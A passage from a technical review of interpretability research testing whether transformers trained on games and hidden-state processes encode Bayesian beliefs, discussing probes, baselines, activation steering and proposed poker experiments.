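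For every pair of beliefs, Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the corresponding points that the linear map produced from the activations. These distances matched the distances between the exact beliefs with an R squared of 0.95, but matched those between next-token predictions with an R squared of only 0.31. For Mess3, both matches were close, as they must be when one set of distances is a rescaled copy of the other.

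This contrast is the best evidence in the paper. If the activations held only next-token probabilities, the linear map could not have separated beliefs that share the same prediction. The result also addresses the worry that a linear probe only adds up stored tokens. In RRXOR, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every point in the cycle, and no two bits are correlated, so a linear probe on the raw bits could not recover the position in the cycle. The network must therefore have combined the bits before the probe was applied.

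In Kuhn poker, the belief about the first player's card is likewise irrelevant to the token right after a bet but relevant to the one after that. The RRXOR result makes it more plausible that a network would keep such a belief until it becomes relevant.

However, Shai and colleagues recovered the RRXOR beliefs only after joining the activations of all layers into one long vector. No single layer was enough, and the final layer represented the beliefs poorly. Both poker studies probed one layer at a time, so they could have missed a belief spread across layers. A longer vector also gives a linear map more features to use, including combinations of bits that even a network with random weights would produce. Shai and colleagues describe the cross-validation and the shuffle only for Mess3. For RRXOR, they show that the map's error fell as the network's predictions improved, which would be surprising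 if the map relied on combinations that random weights also produce.

They state several limits. Their processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They found the beliefs but did not test whether the network has a circuit that updates them. The hand-built RRXOR network shows that a network can predict well without a linear belief. For larger processes, the exact beliefs soon become impractical to compute.

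### How attention builds the estimate

Bayes' rule computes each belief from the one before, while a transformer processes all the tokens in its context in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a transformer handles this difference. They trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and examined the activations after attention and again after the MLP, the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately.

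After attention, the activations formed a fractal, but the wrong one. It matched a formula in which every token contributes a separate correction to the starting belief:

estimate = Pr(S) + Σₛ [Pr(S | token s) − Pr(S)]

S is the current hidden state, and s runs over the tokens so far. Attention can compute this because it adds up contributions from earlier tokens. The MLP then stretched and compressed the pattern into the exact belief geometry.

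In one version, the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and emits that state's letter with probability 0.6. After A and then B, the exact belief is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17) and the sum gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13). After a long run of As, the exact belief in state 1 levels off at 0.82 while the sum rises to 0.93, because each A adds to the sum as if it were new evidence.

A linear probe on stored tokens can produce any sum of this form. Because the sum is so close to the exact posterior, such a probe could score well on Mess3 even if the network had computed nothing. Evidence of computation therefore has to come from the gap between the sum and the posterior, and in these networks the gap closes only after the MLP. A poker study could look for the same two stages, with separate contributions from each action after attention and the exact posterior later.

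The theory also predicted details of the network's weights. In this version of Mess3, a token's evidence about the current state fades by a factor of 0.55 per step, and the network's attention to earlier tokens fell at about that rate. When the process changes state very often, the factor becomes negative, so evidence for a state becomes evidence against it one step later. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a network with one attention head (the unit that computes one set of attention weights) predicted worse in these cases and formed an incomplete geometry. Adding a second head, whose contributions pointed the opposite way, fixed both problems.

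Piotrowski and colleagues did not work out how the MLP performs its part, and their formula fitted less well when the tokens were very informative. They also studied only processes in which every sequence of tokens is possible, whereas poker's rules forbid most sequences.

### Later work on richer data

The full belief about five opponents' hands is far too large for a poker network's residual stream, but the network might represent a separate belief about each hand. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) reports that *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Shai and colleagues, found this kind of separation. When several hidden processes jointly generate the text, a transformer learns a separate belief for each, in nearly perpendicular parts of its activations. *Transformers learn factored representations* also shows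 that beliefs should have a geometry because the probability of any future sequence is linear in the belief. A separate range for each of the five opponents would take only about 6,000 probabilities in total. That is still more than the stream's 768 entries, and it would ignore the small dependence between opponents who draw from the same deck.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compared trained transformers with belief propagation, an exact inference algorithm in which parts of a probabilistic model pass messages to each other. The transformers' activations linearly predicted these messages, and successive layers matched successive stages of the algorithm. A match on intermediate steps is harder to explain by stored inputs than a match on the answer alone. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compared networks' predictions with Bayes' rule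 case by case, on tasks with known posteriors and too many hypotheses to memorise.

Jerpelea's own experiment is closer to poker, because the hidden variable only faintly influences otherwise ordinary text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while software added one of eight vectors to its activations at each token, slightly changing its word choice. The active vector was the hidden state. At each new token, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea computed the exact posterior from the writing model's word probabilities and trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text.

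| Reader of the documents | R squared with the exact posterior | Correct guesses of the state |
|---|---|---|
| exact posterior | 1 | 76% |
| network trained on the ring | 0.49 | 58% |
| network trained on text where the state jumps anywhere | 0.41 | 52% |

The network in the last row had learned how each state affects the text but had no chance to learn the ring. It still reached more than four-fifths of the other network's R squared. Jerpelea attributes the 0.08 difference to knowledge of the ring, and supports this by showing that the two networks do equally well on the part of each document before the first state change, where knowing the ring can't help. A poker probe's score could likewise come mostly from general regularities, with only a small part from the inference of interest.

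One plot from the experiment was also misleading. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, and the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. But the activations still carried traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbour, and that alone would arrange the averages in a ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first change of state, the ring disappeared from the plot, though a weaker one remained in other directions, where the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Regular shapes in plots of poker activations should be checked for similar effects.

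### Networks that learn by acting

A network trained to play for reward needs only the beliefs that affect its decisions, unlike one trained to predict records. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action, then measured the mutual information, in bits, between the network's internal state and the exact belief.

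In their T-Maze, an agent sees at the start whether the treasure lies up or down, walks along a corridor of 50 steps, and must turn toward the treasure at the end. The belief can take 102 values, so the mutual information cannot exceed log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. During training, the mutual information rose to about 6.5 bits in the best networks, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the highest return. Across networks and training stages, the correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82.

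This maze tests memory more than inference, because an agent that remembers the first observation is never uncertain. The researchers found the same rise in a maze with random movements and in a task where the agent climbs a mountain using only noisy readings of its altitude. In these two tasks, correlations with return were between 0.55 and 0.60. For the mountain, they approximated the belief with a particle filter, which represents a distribution by a large sample of possible states.

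A network that stored its whole history would get the maximum mutual information, a weakness that Pimentel and colleagues pointed out for probes. In their most useful experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues addressed this by adding variables that drifted at random and had no effect on rewards, and giving the agent noisy readings of them. During training, mutual information rose for the relevant variables and fell for the irrelevant ones, whereas a network that stored everything would have kept both. But the selection was far from complete. With four irrelevant variables, the network's state still held more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

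In poker, a probe may therefore fail on parts of an opponent's range that never affect the player's choices. For example, if a network always folds a weak hand to a large bet, identifying which strong hand the opponent holds would do little to improve its play.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared whole trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained recurrent networks on 14 families of small tasks, such as predicting tosses of a coin with unknown bias or choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode used a new coin or new machines, so the network had to learn about them within 20 steps. The best possible solution is known for every task. For the coin, it requires only the number of heads and the number of tails.

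The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. To compare their internal states, Mikulik and colleagues trained one map from the network's states to the optimal agent's states and another in the opposite direction, then checked whether each translated state still led to the right output. Translating from network to optimal agent worked well, so the network's state contained the counts or something equivalent. The reverse was less accurate. The optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may be in a different state after each, and you can't tell which from the counts alone. They suggest that networks keep such extra distinctions because training doesn't penalise them.

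The reverse map is a useful addition to probing because a network that only stores its input has a different state for every history, even when two histories lead to the same posterior. The closer the states for two such histories are, the less the network can be relying on a stored copy of its input.

On the study's slot-machine tasks, the maps recovered the optimal agent's states from untrained networks about as well as from trained ones. A large random network tends to give every history a distinct internal state, and a strong nonlinear map can work out the counts from that state. However, the untrained networks' outputs were nothing like the optimal agent's. A close match between internal states is therefore weak evidence of learned beliefs unless the outputs match too.

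### Bayesian updating in strategic games

Sobotka and colleagues brought this kind of comparison to games with their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which they adapted from earlier work on models' output probabilities. It compares changes in belief rather than the beliefs themselves. Let b_t be the belief decoded by the probe after t observations, and let z and z′ be two possible values of the hidden variable. The observed update is the change in their log-odds:

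Δ_t = log [b_t(z) / b_t(z′)] − log [b_{t−1}(z) / b_{t−1}(z′)]

By Bayes' rule it should equal the log-likelihood ratio of the new observation o_t, given the earlier history:

Λ_t = log [P(o_t | z) / P(o_t | z′)]

The coefficient is the Pearson correlation between Δ_t and Λ_t across many games. In the matrix game where the first type of opponent plays A 28 per cent of the time and the second 63 per cent, seeing an A should change the log-odds by

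log(0.28 / 0.63) = −0.81

which takes an even belief down to 0.31 for the first type. If the probe's estimate fell only to 0.40, the change would be −0.41, about half as large. Correlation ignores such scaling, so Sobotka and colleagues also report the slope of the line relating observed to correct updates, which would be about 0.5 for a model that always reacted this weakly.

In early rounds of the matrix games, Llama's decoded beliefs changed by about as much as the exact posteriors. The slope relating the two changes then fell below 1, which means that the decoded beliefs reacted too little to new evidence. It was less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. The researchers conclude that the models drift away from Bayesian updating.

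Part of this drift could come from the probe. Its softmax treats the activations as if they stored log-odds linearly, but Shai and colleagues found that their networks stored probabilities linearly. As a belief becomes more certain, the same evidence changes its probability less. For example, seeing a B should raise a belief of 0.50 in the first type to 0.66, but a belief of 0.92 only to 0.96. If Llama stored exact probabilities linearly, the probe would show ever smaller updates even though the model was updating perfectly. The coefficient also declined for the models' stated beliefs, which don't pass through a probe, so the probe is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The stated beliefs of the reasoning models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted more slowly.

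Another problem with the poker version is that no one specified the players' policies. To get the likelihoods, Sobotka and colleagues asked the opposing language model how probable its action would have been with each of the 20 cards. They describe the coefficient as a measure of self-consistency, and in poker it tests whether a model interprets bets according to how it would bet itself. It gives little evidence of whether the belief would be accurate against another opponent.

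Even for these opponents, the resulting updates are not exact. The models played at temperature zero, so they always took their most probable action. A true posterior would therefore rule out every card with which the opponent would have acted differently, but the coefficient treats those cards as only less likely. The coefficient also measures only changes in belief, so a belief that starts out badly wrong can still get a perfect score.

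### Testing equity against the range

No one has yet compared a poker model's activations with an exact posterior under known policies. Equity would be a convenient target for such a test, but most of the variation in a hand's equity comes from the visible cards. Researchers would have to remove that part first, then check whether the activations predict the rest.

1. Generate hands with players whose policies are known, and hide the opponents' cards in the records.
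2. Compute the posterior range for each hand, and from it the equity against that range.
3. Predict this equity as well as possible from the visible cards and the equity against random hands, and subtract the prediction. The remainder is due to the betting.
4. Train a probe to predict the remainder from the activations, and score it on new hands.
5. Do the same with a surface baseline that receives the cards and actions, and with an untrained network.

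In the Kuhn game with the one-in-three bluff, the remainder is zero when the second player holds the jack or the king, because the jack always loses and the king always wins. With the queen, it is −1/4 after a bet and +1/2 after a check. The table gives the best R squared that a purely linear probe could reach, depending on what it can read from the activations.

| What the activations contain | Equity against the range | Remainder |
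|---|---|---|
| the second player's card, or its equity against a random card | 0.80 | 0 |
| the card and the action, stored separately | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| the exact belief over both players' cards | 1 | 1 |

A network that ignores the betting scores 0.80 on ordinary equity but zero on the remainder. Stored tokens alone can recover a little over a third of the remainder, so the test also needs the surface baseline.

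Kamel and colleagues have most of what they need to compute posteriors for hold'em, because their simulated players follow written rules. For one opponent, a researcher could rerun those rules for each of the 1,225 possible hands and, say, a thousand randomly drawn playing styles, then reweight these combinations, about 1.2 million in all, after every action. Summing the weights for each hand gives the opponent's range, averaged over styles. With five opponents there are too many combinations to list, but a particle filter could approximate the posterior.

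The labels would need to be precise because the remainder may be small. An equity estimate from 1,000 random deals has a standard error of up to 0.016, which could hide a weak effect. Using more deals would reduce the error. If the probe then predicted ordinary equity well but not the remainder, it would have detected only the strength of the player's own cards.

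## Changing the data and the inputs

A probe that does well on ordinary hands may depend on regularities that happen to hold in those hands. Researchers can check for this without editing the activations, by changing what the network trains on or what it reads. They must first work out how a genuine estimate of the hidden cards should respond. For example, renaming the cards should not change the estimate, while a population of players who bluff more should shift it by exactly the amount Bayes' rule gives.

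### New names for the same cards

Sobotka and colleagues repeated their three-player Kuhn poker experiment with the cards labelled A to T instead of 1 to 20, and with every stack and bet a thousand times larger. In another version they kept the numbers but put the player's own card after the betting history in the prompt. Over 600 hands, linear probes found the opponent's card about as well as before. The matrix games gave similar results when the actions were called Z and Y, and when the prompt described two chief executives choosing business strategies. The main exception was that the smaller models did much worse at inferring the opponent's strategy in the business version.

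So the poker result doesn't depend on a quirk in how the models process the token "20". But the researchers reran the experiment for each version, and they report no test of a probe trained on one version and applied to another. A new probe can learn that T is a high card as easily as that 20 is, and it can add up scores for stored bets in either version. A transferred probe can't do this, because nothing in its training links T or a bet of 15,000 chips to a strong hand. If it still worked, the network must have mapped both versions onto a common estimate. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a network might store the same estimate along different directions for different prompts.

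Decoding was also more stable than play. Llama tended to choose the action labelled A even when the probe's estimate favoured the other action, and it still tended to choose A after the researchers swapped the labels.

### Swapping suits

Hold'em allows a test of this kind that needs no new labels or training. No suit outranks another, so swapping hearts and spades throughout a record doesn't change the strength of any hand. A hand's equity should be the same under all 24 ways of renaming the four suits, and the opponent's range should change only by the same renaming. The simulated players of Kamel and colleagues act on their equity and playing style, which don't depend on the names of the suits, so each renamed record was as likely to appear in training as the original.

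A researcher would run all 24 versions of a record through the frozen network and apply one frozen probe. Because the true equity z is the same in every version, the probe's average squared error on the hand splits into two parts:

average of (ẑ − z)² = (average of ẑ − z)² + variance of ẑ

The variance is the part of the error that comes only from how the suits are named. Kamel and colleagues' probe left at least 65 per cent of the variation in equity unexplained, and this calculation would show how much of that comes from the suit names. The same test can be applied to the flop (the first three public cards, which are revealed together), because its cards can be written in six orders.

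Large differences between versions would be strong evidence that the model does not compute a posterior over the hidden cards. Small differences would prove little, because a model could also produce them by using a memorised table of starting hands, equity against random cards, or the crude rule that big bets mean strong hands.

### Different routes to the same position

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied a related idea to the streets of Manhattan. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between pairs of intersections, then looked for different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The same moves are possible after either route, so the transformer should allow the same continuations.

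For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the network rated plausible after one route. They checked whether the network also gave every turn in those continuations a probability above 1 per cent after the other route. A single turn that did not exceed this threshold counted as failure.

| Training data | Linear probe's accuracy on the current intersection | Share of pairs treated alike |
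|---|---|---|
| shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 |
| shortest routes with simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 |
| random walks | 99% | 0.50 |

The probes nearly always located the car correctly, but the networks' predictions still depended on the route it had taken. As a result, the network trained on shortest routes handled detours badly. It completed 99 per cent of its trips validly without them, but only 69 per cent when random detours replaced 1 per cent of its turns, and fewer than one in ten when they replaced 10 per cent.

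The contrast is sharper for Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one network on 20 million random legal games and another on roughly 112,000 championship games. Their best nonlinear probes classified 98.3 per cent of squares correctly for the random-game network and 90.6 per cent for the championship network. When Vafa and colleagues compared openings that lead to the same board, the random-game network scored 0.98 and the championship network scored 0.00. The probe results alone would have made the two networks look fairly similar.

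A poker version can't use lists of permitted continuations, because the legal bets depend only on what everyone can see. A network could follow the rules perfectly without representing the opponent's cards. Researchers would instead need pairs of records with the same stacks, pot and public cards, but different betting that leads to the same posterior over the opponent's cards. They could then measure the total variation distance between the network's predictions for the rest of each hand.

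### Learning a new task from a few examples

A network may treat two records alike when predicting tokens without having a general tendency to do so. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for this tendency with what they call an inductive bias probe. They give each state of the world a random label, 0 or 1, and train the whole network a little further on a few labelled examples, whereas an ordinary probe is a small model trained on frozen activations. They then look at how the network labels new inputs. A network organised around the state should give the same label to inputs that share a state and often give different labels to inputs that don't.

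Their clearest example comes from astronomy. A transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions with an R squared above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a model that received the masses, distances and velocities directly.

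In Othello, a pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Vafa and colleagues found that the pretrained networks tended to confuse boards with the same legal next moves. A poker network could similarly group hands that lead to the same next action, even if the opponent's likely cards differ.

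The score for telling boards apart is open to an objection, because a network that stored every square perfectly might still give similar labels to boards that differ in one square. Nothing in a handful of examples suggests that one square should matter so much. The low score for identical boards is stronger evidence that the network relies on something besides the board, since a network that relied only on the board would have to label them alike. But this doesn't show that the board is missing from the activations. Mikulik and colleagues' networks held the information an optimal agent needs, along with extra information about the order of events, and further training could make a network rely on that extra information.

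### Keeping the activations and changing the rules

Researchers can also change what the inputs mean while keeping the network and the inputs the same. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used this method to separate what the network computes from what the probe computes. They trained a transformer on short programs that use five commands to steer a robot around a grid. Each training example gave five pairs of grids and then the program. The pairs showed the world before and after the program ran, but never in between. Probes of the activations then recovered the robot's position and direction after each command, and whether an obstacle was in front of it.

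The activations might have held only the starting grids and a list of commands, and the probe might have learned to execute the commands itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings and worked out where the robot would have gone. They then trained new probes to predict these positions from the original activations. If the activations held only the grids and the commands, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the old ones. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent, as a geometric mean over the three facts about the robot.

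| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right turns swapped | All five commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the swapped meanings than with the original ones. This gap also tended to widen as the network learned to write correct programs, as we would expect if it was learning to track the robot.

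For a fair test, Jin and Rinard require the new meanings to be a reshuffling of the language's existing ones and the commands to still combine in the same way. The random labels of a control task break the second requirement, since no step-by-step procedure produces them. A probe would fail on such labels even if the activations contained a perfect list of commands.

Their own reshuffling isn't quite fair, however. Two of the five original commands turn the robot, while four of the reassigned ones do, so its direction changes more often and may be harder to work out from a list of commands. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but the strongest probe lost only 1.7 points under that swap. The prompt also contains the final grids, which are correct only under the original meanings, so activations that merely stored those grids could give the original probe an advantage.

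In hold'em, a researcher could recompute every posterior over the hidden cards as if players bet small with the hands they actually bet big, and big with the hands they actually bet small. A new probe would have to learn from these posteriors instead of the actual cards, because the players chose their bets by the original policy. Training a surface baseline on each set of posteriors would show whether the new set is inherently harder to predict.

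Kuhn poker is too small for this test. The second player can face only six combinations of card and action, and each gives a different belief about the two cards the opponent could hold, so a linear probe could convert the old posteriors into the new ones without loss. In hold'em, many betting sequences lead to nearly the same range. If the activations held only the range, a probe couldn't recover the betting sequence, and the new posteriors would be harder to decode.

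### The same bet from a different kind of player

The opposite design keeps the record the same and changes the correct answer. Suppose the second player holds the queen and the first player bets. In every population, the first player always bets with a king and never with a queen, and only how often the first player bluffs varies.

| How often the first player bets a jack | Probability of a king | Queen's equity |
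|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | 0 |
| one time in three | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| always | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If researchers trained one network on each population, all three would receive identical tokens for this situation, but the estimates in their activations should differ as the table shows. Equity against a random card is 1/2 in every population, so a probe that had found only this equity would output the same value for all three networks.

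Each probe normally learns from its own population's cards, so it could pick up the bluffing rate from those labels. Its answers would then shift correctly even if the activations encoded only the tokens. Researchers can avoid this by leaving hands with a queen and a bet out of the probe's training. They can also have the network itself predict the card that the first player shows after a call, instead of using a probe.

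A shift in the network's own predictions could show that it has learned from how people bet, but not that it combines separate pieces of evidence. In the middle population, when the second player calls with a queen, the first player turns over a king three times in four. A network could have memorised that proportion for that card and bet, and the proportion would change with the population just as the posterior does.

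No one has reported such an experiment for poker. Kamel and colleagues used a single simulated population and write that they could not validate their results on additional datasets. But their simulator has a setting for bluff frequency, and training took about seven hours, so using three populations would be feasible.

The closest study concerns Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In *Transformers Learn Transition Dynamics when Trained to Predict Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) varied the players and the notation but kept the rules fixed. Some players had learned the value of each move by trial and error, while others used a tree search that rates a move by simulating many continuations. The transformers saw either the column of each disc or its full coordinates.

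Probes then estimated how highly the players rated each column. For the tree-search players, the nonlinear probes' mean squared error fell from about 0.041 after the first layer to 0.019 or 0.020 after the last, whichever notation the network had read. That fall is better evidence than the comparison with probes trained on random vectors, which Chen and colleagues emphasise. The random-vector probes had an error of 1.41, but the ratings lie between 0 and 1, so always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25 if it is averaged over the columns in the usual way.

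Each probe also learned from the ratings of the players its network had trained on, so good scores in both populations don't show that the networks had learned different ratings. Researchers could test for this by probing both networks for both kinds of rating, using the same positions. If the networks had learned different ratings, the probes should recover the ratings of each network's own players more accurately.

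Changing the training population can also change how well a network predicts play without much change in how accurately probes decode the game state. Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, trained transformers on either human or random games of checkers. The network trained on random games rarely produced a fully legal sequence, but linear probes recovered the board from it about as accurately as from the network trained on human games. A poker study that compares populations should therefore report both how well each network predicts play and how accurate its probes are.

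### Combinations missing from training

To tell whether a network has memorised pairs or combines evidence, researchers have to test it on combinations it has never seen. In an early example, Li and colleagues removed every Othello game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. They then trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent for the network trained on all openings.

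The network can't have memorised the test games, because none were in its training data. But as Li and colleagues point out, different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so many boards from the test games could still have occurred in training. A large collection of local rules learned from the other openings would also apply to the test games.

Later work tested a chess model on positions further from its training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found that a 270-million-parameter transformer kept choosing valid moves in situations very different from those it had trained on. They also tested it on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions.

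Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for failures. A program played White against each of 24 chess transformers, making only legal moves and trying to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 made errors. When the program chose the moves that made an illegal reply most likely, it succeeded in at least 97 per cent of games against every network trained on random games. The two studies are compatible, since a network can handle most strange positions and still fail in the ones an opponent selects.

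Balogh and Jelasity also had the program choose the moves that most confused a linear probe of the board. For all twelve networks trained on random games, this provoked fewer illegal moves than random play did. If the networks had relied on the board that the probe decoded, confusing the probe should have provoked more. A poker researcher could similarly search for betting sequences on which the probe's output differs most from the exact posterior, and check whether the network's predictions get worse on the same hands.

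The test for a belief about hidden cards needs pieces of evidence that the network has seen separately but never together. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand. The opponent raises two times in three with a strong hand and one time in three with a weak one, and otherwise calls. Later, the opponent makes a large bet 60 per cent of the time with a strong hand and 20 per cent with a weak one, regardless of whether they raised or called earlier.

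| Earlier action | Later action | Probability of a strong hand | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| call | small bet | 0.20 | yes |
| call | large bet | 0.60 | yes |
| raise | small bet | 0.50 | yes |
| raise | large bet | 0.86 | no |

A network that used the most similar sequence it had memorised would output 0.50 or 0.60. It could reach 0.86, a higher probability than any in its training data, only by combining the two actions. A wrong answer would be less conclusive than a right one, because the training data doesn't guarantee that a large bet means the same after a raise as after a call. The test is fairer in a game with many actions, where the training data includes all but a few pairs.

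Deleting the hands with the missing pair, as Li and colleagues did with openings, would skew the training data. Strong hands are more likely to continue a raise with a large bet, so deletion removes more strong hands than weak ones. In this example, strong hands make up two-thirds of all raises but only half of the raises that remain, so a network trained on the remaining hands would correctly learn that a raise is weaker evidence of strength. It would be safer to keep the hands with the missing pair and replace everything from the large bet onwards with an end marker.

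A linear probe could get 0.86 itself by adding up scores learned from the three familiar sequences, so a correct answer would not show whether the network or the probe had combined the evidence. The best combinations to hold out are therefore those where adding these scores gives the wrong answer.

The earlier example with two types of Kuhn player has this property, because a known bluff makes a king less likely after a bet but more likely after a check. Suppose the training data for both the network and the probe omit only the hands in which the second player holds the queen and a player with a known bluff bets. Adding up scores from the other three situations would imply that a known bluff raises the probability of a king after a bet from 0.75 to 0.79, but the correct posterior falls to 0.60. The network could learn the correct posterior from hands in which the second player holds a jack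 or a king, since those hands still show how often known bluffers bet with each card.

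## Editing the activations

A network could combine evidence correctly on hands it has never seen and still not use the resulting estimate when it acts. To test whether it does, researchers change the estimate in the network's activations and observe the output. If the network relies on the decoded estimate, the edit should change its play the same way new evidence would.

In one Kuhn poker hand, the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. Calling costs one chip and wins a pot of four if the first player is bluffing with a jack, so a call gains 4q − 1 chips on average, where q is the probability of a jack. At the equilibrium value of 1/4, the gain is zero. If an edit raises the network's estimate of q to 1/2, the expected gain becomes one chip, and a network that plays to win should call more often. If the second player holds the king, the same edit should not affect the decision,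 because the king always wins.

The edit should have a different effect on a network trained to predict game records. The first player's card doesn't affect the reply to the bet, so the predicted reply should stay the same. Only the card that the network predicts the first player will show after a call should change. A researcher who looked for extra calls would wrongly conclude that the network didn't use the belief.

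### Steering and erasing

Steering means adding a chosen vector v to the activations h while the network runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α controls the size of the edit. Often v comes from a linear probe, which has one weight vector for each card. If d is the jack's weight vector minus the king's, then adding αd raises the probe's log-odds of a jack against a king by α‖d‖², where ‖d‖ is the length of d. Moving the probe's estimate from 1/4 to 1/2 means raising the log-odds by log 3, or 1.10, so α should be 1.10 / ‖d‖². Researchers can also build v without a probe by subtracting the average activations in one kind of game from the average in another.

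Erasing a direction removes the differences between hands along it:

h′ = h − ((h − h̄) · u) u

Here u is a vector of length 1 and h̄ is the average activation vector. After the edit, every hand has the same value along u. A new probe can often find the same property along other directions, so researchers repeat the step until new linear probes fail. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used this kind of erasure in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether language models rely on the grammatical properties that probes can decode. With erasure, researchers can predict only that the network will lose whatever it used the estimate for, whereas with steering they can predict which way the output should move and, with a calibrated dose, how far.

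### Moving discs and pieces

The method's best results come from board games. Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the activations of an Othello-playing network until the output of a nonlinear board probe showed one disc with its colour changed. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them. Some of the edited boards could not be reached by legal play, so the network can't have memorised moves for them.

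The edit had to be repeated at several layers in a row. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back, and the disc stayed changed only after further edits.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got equally good results by adding a single probe vector at every layer, and could also empty a square this way. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) also reports nearly perfect edits with probe directions.

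Karvonen (2024) applied the test to chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, using networks trained on 16 million human games. Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted that piece's probe vector from the activations, and checked whether the network's next moves were legal on a board without that piece. The chess figures below are for the larger of two networks.

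| Edit | Measure | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello: recolour a disc by gradient descent | errors per position | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| the same, on unreachable boards | errors per position | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Othello: recolour a disc with one vector | errors per position | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Othello: empty a square with one vector | errors per position | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Chess: remove a piece | legal moves on the edited board | 40.5% | 92.0% |
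| Chess: raise the players' skill, normal start | games won | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| Chess: raise the players' skill, after 20 random moves | games won | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The last two rows are the nearest precedent for poker. The game text doesn't include the players' ratings, so the network can only estimate skill from the moves. Karvonen obtained one skill vector by subtracting the average activations in 2,000 games between weak players from the average in 2,000 games between strong players, and another from a probe. After 20 random moves, the network may continue the game as weak players would, which would explain why raising its estimate of skill helps much more in those games.

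Subtracting the vector cut the win rate to 5.9 per cent on those boards, but almost any damage to a network can make it lose. An increase in the win rate is much harder to get by accident. Still, the experiment checked only the direction of the change, and nobody had worked out how many more games the network should win for a given rise in estimated skill.

### Local rules and world models

The Othello edits show that later layers use the board state, but they don't show how earlier layers compute it. The finding that the network relies on many local rules led some researchers to doubt that it has a world model.

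Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. They trained small decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board, and the trees fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. When they replaced well-fitted neurons with the trees' outputs, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. They also switched off the neurons for one pattern of discs at a time. This lowered the probability of the move that the pattern made legal by 0.057 on average, compared with 0.031 when a different pattern made the same move legal. So the rules matter, but they don't explain everything the network does. Singh and colleagues mention other work that found disc-flipping circuits that don't follow such rules.

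The sceptics' best evidence is that the network trained on championship games can predict different moves for identical boards. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, take this to mean that a network can play legally and have a decodable board while probably relying on memorised sequences. Karvonen reported that board edits also worked poorly on a network trained on human games, and suspected that its training set was too small. Cao and colleagues found that even the network trained on random games is imperfect late in the game, giving illegal moves a combined probability of 7.1 per cent by move 58.

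One reply is that the rules depend on the state of the board. A typical neuron in the later layers responds when one square is empty, the next is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", and it can't do this unless earlier layers have computed who owns those squares. Local rules may also be the only practical method for a network with eight layers. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board one move at a time would take about 60 layers.

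The probes have also held up against a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a linear probe recovered 92 per cent of what that baseline missed. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models learned the board layout, which broadens the evidence but doesn't settle how any of them computes it.

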